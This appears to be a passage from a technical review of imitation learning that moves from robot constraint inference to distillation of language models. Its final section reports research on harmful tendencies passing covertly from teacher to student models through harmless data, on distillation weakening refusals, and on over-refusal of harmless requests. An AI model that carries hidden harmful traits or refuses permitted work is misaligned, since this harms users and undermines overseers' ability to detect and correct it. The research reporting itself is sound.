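Existing offline methods for inferring constraints need examples of behaviour that may break them, which can be dangerous to collect. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate the examples in a learned model instead. They alter the expert's trajectories slightly to earn more reward and treat the altered versions as probable violations, since the expert could have chosen them and did not. They also look for places where the expert passed up an easy gain in reward, which they take as evidence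 of a constraint. In simulated robot tasks, their method recovered constraints better than earlier offline methods.

The main version of the method assumes that the reward is known and that no small change would have improved the expert's behaviour without breaking a rule. A driver who doesn't know about the shortcut, or prefers the scenery on the longer road, violates these assumptions and would make the harmless shortcut look forbidden. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses differences in taste by grouping demonstrations according to the experts' preferences and inferring the rules that all the groups share, but experts' mistakes remain a problem.

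Much of the evidence also comes from artificial demonstrators. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that Safety-Gymnasium, a common set of simulated safety tasks, had no public human demonstrations, and the study's researchers recorded their own with a keyboard.

### Asking the expert when unsure

If the expert is available while the policy runs, the learner can ask for help instead of guessing what is allowed. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that does this and proved how it behaves. It keeps a list of candidate models of the expert and updates the probability of each one whenever the expert acts. It then chooses its next action in three steps:

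1. Keep the plausible models. A model is plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the more likely models.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it.
3. Use the remaining probability to ask the expert, who then chooses the action.

Suppose two models are plausible. According to one, the expert turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. According to the other, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The learner turns left with probability 0.6, turns right with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3.

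As long as the true model stays on the plausible list, the learner is never more likely than the expert to choose a given action by itself, so it never chooses an action that the expert would never take. If the true model has initial probability w, it always stays on the list with probability at least 1 − α/w. A smaller α therefore makes the learner safer, but also makes it ask more often.

The questions become rarer over time. If |A| is the number of possible actions, the cubes of the probabilities of asking, added up over all future steps, have an expected total of at most

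|A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

A finite total does not mean that the questions ever stop. For example, a learner that asks with probability 1/√t at step t would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

Cohen and colleagues also bound the probability of any bad event in terms of its probability under the expert. As the expert's probability goes to zero, so does the learner's. Unlike most earlier theory, the result doesn't require the environment to restart after a failure. But the bound is extremely weak for ordinary parameter values. With two actions, 100 steps, w = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the true model stays on the list with probability at least 0.9. The bound on the learner's accident probability is then below 100% only if the expert's probability is below about 10^−923, so it is uninformative for an accident that the expert has once in a million drives.

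The learner did much better than this in a toy example, where it recommended restaurants to three clients with fixed but random tastes. A client left if the recommendations clearly did not match their preferences. No client left in 20 runs, and the learner asked the expert roughly 490 questions per run, or about 4% of the recommendations it had to make. But the expert exactly matched one of about half a million candidate models. The theorems assume such a match, and a person is unlikely to provide one. The method also needs an expert who can answer in time, which is realistic for restaurant recommendations but much less so for a car in fast traffic.

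### Staying close to a learned copy

An approach that takes less compute is to train a model of the expert once, then allow a policy trained to maximise reward to differ from it only slightly. This is common practice in training language models. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this approach can fail even if the model of the expert is very good.

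KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a policy can be far from the expert even if it is close to a copy that is close to the expert. Suppose the expert never runs a red light, but the copy does so 0.5% of the time because its training data cannot rule it out. The forward KL from the expert to the copy is only about 0.005. A policy identical to the copy has zero divergence from it, but the reverse KL from the policy to the expert is infinite. If running red lights earns reward, the policy can do so more often than the copy and still stay close to it.

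The problem is worse in unfamiliar situations. Suppose no recording includes a flooded tunnel. The rule "drive like the expert, but accelerate whenever a tunnel is flooded" then fits all the recordings as well as the correct rule, so a careful statistical learner must give it some probability. If describing the exception takes k extra bits, that probability is at least about 2^−k times that of the correct rule. A policy can then follow the exception with a total KL divergence of at most about 0.69k nats, however long the behaviour lasts. More recordings of dry tunnels do not help, because both rules predict them equally well.

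The proof concerns an idealised learner that considers every computable rule, and the researchers acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. They saw part of it in an experiment where a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With total KL divergence limited to 20 per conversation, the model learned to send empty messages, and most of the divergence came from the first few.

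As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose staying close to the cautious learner from the earlier work, which assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model. If the true expert is among the plausible models, that probability is never higher than the expert's. A policy's reverse KL from the cautious learner is then at least as large as its reverse KL from the expert, so a limit on the first also limits the second. Nobody has found a practical way to compute such a learner for a large model. Several separately trained networks could stand in for the list of plausible models, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might miss the same possibility.

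### When the demonstrator is unsafe

Asking the expert and staying close to a copy come with guarantees only relative to the expert, who may be unsafe. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) studied this with a simulated racing car whose expert, a planning program, was fast but often left the track. A safety filter replaces a risky action with the closest of 57 alternatives that it can certify. It certifies an action if the car could take it, then brake and steer to the middle, and stay on the track for the next 15 steps.

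The method uses the filter only in training, and the final policy races without it. After each imitation step, training takes up to eight further steps that pull the network's actions towards the filter's corrections. The training data came from DAgger. An episode counts as a violation if the car leaves the track or turns more than 90 degrees from the track's direction.

| Driver | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
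|---|---|---|
| Expert | 26% | 5.171 s |
| Expert with the filter running | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Cloned from the expert | 15% | 5.144 s |
| Cloned from the filtered expert | 7% | 5.189 s |
| Cloned with a safety penalty, best weight | 6% | 5.136 s |
| Cloned with separate safety steps | 1% | 5.139 s |

The fourth row shows most clearly that safe demonstrations alone do not make a safe policy. The learner in that row copied corrections from an expert that never left the track when its filter was on, but it still had violations in 7% of episodes.

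Cao and Borrelli prove that their safety steps can bring the actions into the safe set, but only in the training states and under conditions that the racing task did not meet. The improvement came mostly from the data, because a policy with safety steps visits different states during training, and the expert's actions in those states are safer to copy. An ordinary cloned policy trained from scratch had violations in 4% of episodes when its data came from a run with safety steps, and in 31% when the data came from an ordinary run. Cao and Borrelli still recommend a filter during use as a fallback.

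*DexDICE* assumes that experts have faults and combines recordings from two of them, one fast but risky and the other careful but slow. The learner minimises its reverse KL from the fast expert, but may only use state-action pairs that the careful expert has also used. It does not have to match how often the careful expert uses each pair, so it need not drive as slowly. The method assumes that everything the careful expert did was safe, and it works only if the two experts' behaviour overlaps.

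*DexDICE* kept its average cost within the limit on 31 of 38 simulated tasks. On 19 of the 38, it had the best return of the methods that stayed within the limit. DemoDICE-S, which matches the careful expert's whole distribution, stayed within the limit on 32 tasks but had lower average returns in all three groups of tasks. *DexDICE* therefore performed better at a similar level of safety.

The researchers also trained a wheeled robot to drive past two obstacles, using 114 recordings that a person made with a joystick. Ten were labelled fast, ten were labelled careful, and the rest had no label. Each method had ten trials. The last column gives the share of time the robot spent too close to an obstacle.

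| Method | Reached the goal | Time to goal | Time too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the careful recordings | 8 of 10 | 36.0 s | 3.81% |
| Cloning recordings that a safety classifier accepted | 6 of 10 | 15.8 s | 6.38% |
| FISOR-IL, with estimated costs | 8 of 10 | 16.9 s | 4.89% |
| DemoDICE-U | 8 of 10 | 15.9 s | 0.69% |
| *DexDICE* | 10 of 10 | 16.9 s | 0.00% |

The robot that cloned only careful driving was slow and still got too close to the obstacles, much like the racing policy cloned from a filtered expert. Only *DexDICE* had no violations in its ten trials, but that result is statistically compatible with a violation rate of up to a quarter.

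Its theorem guarantees that, with high probability, an ideal policy that takes only permitted actions never visits the unsafe region. The guarantee does not cover the trained policy, which draws its actions from a bell curve and so gives every action some probability. Replacing each forbidden action with a permitted one before the robot moves substantially reduces this mismatch but modestly lowers the policy's return. It cannot remove the mismatch completely, because the robot may reach a state where the careful expert's recordings provide no permitted action.

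## The same objectives in language models

A large language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, so training it on written examples is also imitation learning. The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old text with that token added, so the dynamics are known. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) sets the problem up this way to apply GAIL and IQ-Learn to text. The expert can be a person, but it is often a larger model, the *teacher*, which a smaller *student* learns to imitate. Researchers call this *distillation*.

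### Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning

*Supervised fine-tuning* makes the tokens of example answers more probable. It minimises the sum of −log π(next token | text so far), which is the behaviour cloning loss. Up to a constant, this is the forward KL between the expert's and the student's distributions over whole answers. (Wulfmeier and colleagues name the two KL directions the other way round.)

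Language models avoid several difficulties of robot control. Tokens come from a finite list, so the student can match the expert's choice exactly, and the exponential lower bound for continuous actions does not apply. The state contains everything written so far, so a student that matches the frequency of every state-action pair also matches the frequency of every whole answer, unlike the van that chose a side at random at each of two obstacles. The current state and the chosen token also determine the next state, which removes the bias IQ-Learn has when it sees only one of several possible next states.

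Compounding error remains a problem because a student trained only on expert text has never had to continue from its own mistakes. A van can steer back to the middle of the lane, but a language model normally can't delete a token, so a mistake stays in the state even if the model writes a correction. Wulfmeier and colleagues discuss an earlier method, SequenceMatch, which adds a special token that lets the model go back and change a choice.

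### On-policy distillation

In *on-policy distillation*, the student trains on its own text. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a simple version:

1. The student writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The teacher computes the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens.
3. Each token earns the reward log π_teacher − log π_student.
4. A policy-gradient step makes tokens with above-average rewards more probable.

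The average reward is the negative reverse KL divergence between the student's and teacher's next-token distributions, in the states the student visits. Both models' token probabilities are available, so the method needs no discriminator, and training is not adversarial because the teacher is fixed. Like DAgger, the method gets expert feedback on the learner's own states, but a teacher model can score a whole answer in one pass, which no human expert could do.

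This version credits each token only with its own reward, not its effect on later states, so it does not exactly minimise the reverse KL between whole answers. Thinking Machines Lab tried counting later rewards too and saw no improvement. In one of its examples, a student model answered a question about ice cubes in a frying pan using only arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong approach, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

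Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the text so far is "At the junction, drivers must". The table shows how a small gradient step would change the network's raw score for each word under each KL direction, leaving out the step-size factor.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Change under forward KL | Reward in step 3 | Change under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.61 |
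| yield | 0.49 | 0.01 | +0.48 | +3.89 | +0.05 |
| accelerate | 0.01 | 0.30 | −0.29 | −3.40 | −0.66 |

The forward KL is 1.71 and the reverse KL is 1.20. Under the forward KL, the change for each word is the teacher's probability minus the student's, so the step mainly teaches the student to write "yield". Under the reverse KL, the change is the student's probability times the amount by which the word's reward exceeds the average of −1.20, so the step mainly replaces "accelerate" with "stop". The reward for "yield" is high, but the student rarely learns from it because it writes the word only once in 100 attempts. With enough training, minimising either KL would reach the teacher's probabilities if the network could represent them.

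This is why on-policy distillation usually follows supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with the forward KL raises the probability of tokens that the student would hardly ever generate, and distillation with the reverse KL then adjusts the probabilities of those it already generates.

### From MiniLLM to current practice

Two papers from 2023 established the approach. MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, minimises the reverse KL on student-written text. Generalised knowledge distillation, by Agarwal and colleagues, allows training on a mixture of student and teacher text, with a choice of divergences.

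In 2025, the Qwen3 team compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation on a student model that scored 55.0% on AIME'24, a set of mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800. Thinking Machines Lab set out to reproduce this saving in compute, and used on-policy distillation to take a fine-tuned student from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. It estimates that reaching 70% by further fine-tuning would have needed 9 to 30 times as much compute, but this relies on extrapolating the fine-tuning curve from 400,000 prompts to two million.

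*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls on-policy distillation a core technique for training models after their initial training on general text. Some developers now use several specialist teachers, and *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version that sends each prompt to the relevant one. To save compute, *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) compares the teacher and student only on the student's 16 most probable tokens. This makes it even harder for the student to learn a word like "yield" that it almost never writes.

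A higher-scoring teacher does not always train a better student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that for distillation to work, the teacher and student need compatible ways of reasoning, and the teacher must have abilities the student has not already encountered in training. The teacher's guidance also gets less reliable further into the student's answer, according to *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026). By then the text may be unlike anything the teacher would have written.

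Comparisons with supervised fine-tuning often change both the source of the text and the direction of the KL. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied these separately, along with the learning rate, in two model families. The forward KL worked well regardless of the text's source, whereas the reverse KL did better on student-generated text. The direction of the KL affected performance more clearly than the source of the text did.

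### When the teacher's probabilities are hidden

Companies that sell access to a model often provide only its answers, not its token probabilities. The usual solution is to fine-tune the student on those answers. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, bring back the discriminator instead. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), gives each answer y a score V(y). For a teacher answer and a student answer to the same prompt, the discriminator's probability of identifying the teacher's correctly is

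1 / (1 + exp(V(student's answer) − V(teacher's answer))).

Training begins with a warm-up, in which the student learns to copy teacher answers and the discriminator learns to tell the two models apart. Each later step works as follows:

1. The student writes eight answers to each prompt.
2. The discriminator scores them, and each score is the reward for the whole answer.
3. The student takes a policy-gradient step towards the answers that scored above the average of their group.
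4. The discriminator takes a step to raise the probability above, using the new answers.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) shows that GAD's ideal reward for a whole answer is log(teacher's probability/student's probability), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when the student's answers to the same prompt are compared within a group. GAD's ideal reward is therefore the same as AIRL's, and a small training step on it lowers the reverse KL.

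Ye and colleagues used about 200,000 prompts with answers from GPT-5-Chat. GPT-4o judged each student's answers against its own reference answers, and a score of 50 means equal quality. The teacher scored 51.7 on the main test set.

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned on teacher's answers | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
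| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

Human raters also preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in almost all comparisons. But the largest student's answers averaged 439 tokens after GAD, compared with 322 before training and 329 for the teacher. Judges may favour longer answers, and writing a third more than the teacher makes the student easy to tell apart from it, so part of the improvement may not come from imitation.

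Freezing the discriminator caused a much larger drift. Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator on the answers of a fixed student, then used it as the reward without updating it further. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, because such text scored well even though it did not resemble the teacher's. A discriminator that keeps training is trained on these answers too and can learn to score them lower. GAD ran for thousands of steps without a similar collapse.

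The two networks also have to stay balanced. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. Giving the 3-billion-parameter student a larger discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8.

Ma and colleagues add a replay buffer of 4,096 earlier comparisons to keep the discriminator from forgetting old mistakes. Half of each discriminator batch comes from this buffer. As with the van, old data can make the reward lag behind the current policy. The buffer still improved average scores by 1 to 2 points over GAD for two students and three judges. In the one run they analysed in detail, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times.

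Ma and colleagues' results also suggest that plain GAD has a smaller advantage than first reported. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, it beat fine-tuning by an average of 0.5 and 0.1 points under two judges and 1.9 under the third.

### Inverse reinforcement learning on text

Wulfmeier and colleagues rewrote IQ-Learn as supervised fine-tuning with one extra term. It minimises the average, over the expert's text, of

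−log π(a|s) + λ × (log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′))²,

where s′ is the text after token a and V is the soft value, which comes directly from the network's raw scores. With λ = 0 this is behaviour cloning. The squared term penalises large implied rewards and links each token to the value of the text that follows. Training needs only the recorded text, and for the smallest model an update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for fine-tuning.

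They tested the method on summarisation, translation and school mathematics, with models of up to three billion parameters. It improved task performance slightly and the diversity of answers more. GAIL was harder to use. It worked on one family of models only when training started from a fine-tuned student and included extra loss terms, and it was very difficult to stabilise on the other.

Adding student-written text to IQ-Learn increased diversity but hardly improved accuracy. According to Wulfmeier and colleagues, accuracy hardly improved because the student cannot undo a mistake in text, which limits what it can gain from practising recovery. On-policy distillation does benefit from student-written text, perhaps because the teacher scores every token.

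The version with student-written text learned rewards that were informative for some tasks. Their rank correlation with a standard measure of summary quality was 0.64, compared with −0.05 for the rewards implied by fine-tuning. For mathematics the correlation was only 0.17, since correctness depends on the final number and not on most of the text.

Later methods apply the adversarial game to reasoning, where a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* requires the expert's intermediate steps and uses the learned reward to locate errors in them. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) requires only questions and expert answers. The student writes its own reasoning, and a critic compares its answer with the expert's. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) similarly rewards the student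 according to the probability a judge assigns to its answer being the reference one. In these last two methods, the student's reasoning can differ from the expert's, so they imitate much less of the expert's behaviour than cloning does.

### Diversity and earlier skills

The reverse KL tends to make a student's writing less varied. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes how it encourages the student to focus on the teacher's dominant modes. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows that the reverse KL can have the opposite effect when the teacher's outputs are very diverse, but this happened only in toy experiments and not, on average, in large language models.

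A student can also lose skills it had before training. Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen3 model on a mixture of company documents and ordinary chat. Its score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original model as the teacher, then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the company score to 41%.

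In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher has a demonstration in its prompt, and the student is trained to match the teacher without seeing the demonstration. The student learned new tasks better than a model trained with supervised fine-tuning, and forgot much less of what it had already learned.

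Researchers disagree about why on-policy methods forget less. According to *RL's Razor* (2025), forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the new and original models on the new task, and training on the model's own text keeps that divergence small. Piskorz and colleagues found that the learning rate determined forgetting and that the source of the text did not necessarily matter much. Earlier comparisons may have confused the two effects. But Piskorz and colleagues studied only distillation from a stronger model to a weaker one, so their result may not extend to reinforcement learning.

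### Safety training and inherited traits

Many models learn to refuse harmful requests before anyone distils new skills into them. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students more likely to comply with harmful requests. Distillation can also have mixed effects on one model. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), a student of a reasoning model leaked private information in 50% of attacks of one type, compared with 97% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model. But it refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the instruction-tuned model.

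On-policy distillation can pass on a teacher's safety to its student. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) found that on-policy distillation worked better than training on the teacher's text. Training on the text sometimes left the student less robust than ordinary safety training did. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all harmless requests, but the student did not copy this fault.

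A student can also inherit traits that nobody intended to pass on. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained students on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls, and the students came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. A reader could not have found the trait in the numbers, so removing suspicious examples is not a reliable defence.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether the student has to see the teacher's text. They made teachers harmful by fine-tuning them on bad medical or sports answers, then used these teachers to train students on harmless prompts. The table shows how often students from one model family gave coherent but harmful answers. The rate was 6.7% for the students before distillation and 83.3% for the teachers.

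| Training method | Varied harmless prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching the teacher's full distribution on its own answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On-policy distillation transferred the harmful behaviour even though the student trained only on its own text. In a test on another model, filtering out the student's harmful answers during training made no difference. This is consistent with the objective, which moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities for every token, including those in harmless answers. The same mechanism can repair a model. When Askin and colleagues gave harmful students a safe teacher, all three methods brought them close to the original rate.

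It is unclear how general these results are. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found the subliminal effect only under *low-rank training*, which saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Askin and colleagues also used low-rank training, so full training might transfer less. The effect Cloud and colleagues found also depended mainly on the teacher and student sharing a base model.

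In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) nevertheless found transfer between model families. They trained one version of a Qwen3 teacher to accept risks of harm to people and another to avoid them. They then had both teachers answer ordinary science and reasoning questions, and trained students from other families or an older Qwen generation on the correct answers. In a separate test, the students had to choose between a business goal and avoiding harm. A Qwen2.5 student avoided harm 59% of the time when trained on the careful teacher's answers and 31% when trained on the other teacher's. For a Granite student, the rates were 52% and 28%. On-policy distillation also produced gaps, though smaller ones of 7 and 9 percentage points. The effect was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model and depended on the student.

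Part of the effect came from the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have written different words. Leaving these out of training reduced the gap by 29% for the Qwen2.5 student and 59% for the Granite student, with no significant loss of accuracy. Later training on preferred answers made the students more careful, but the harm-accepting teacher's students still avoided harm less often than the original teacher's students after the same training.
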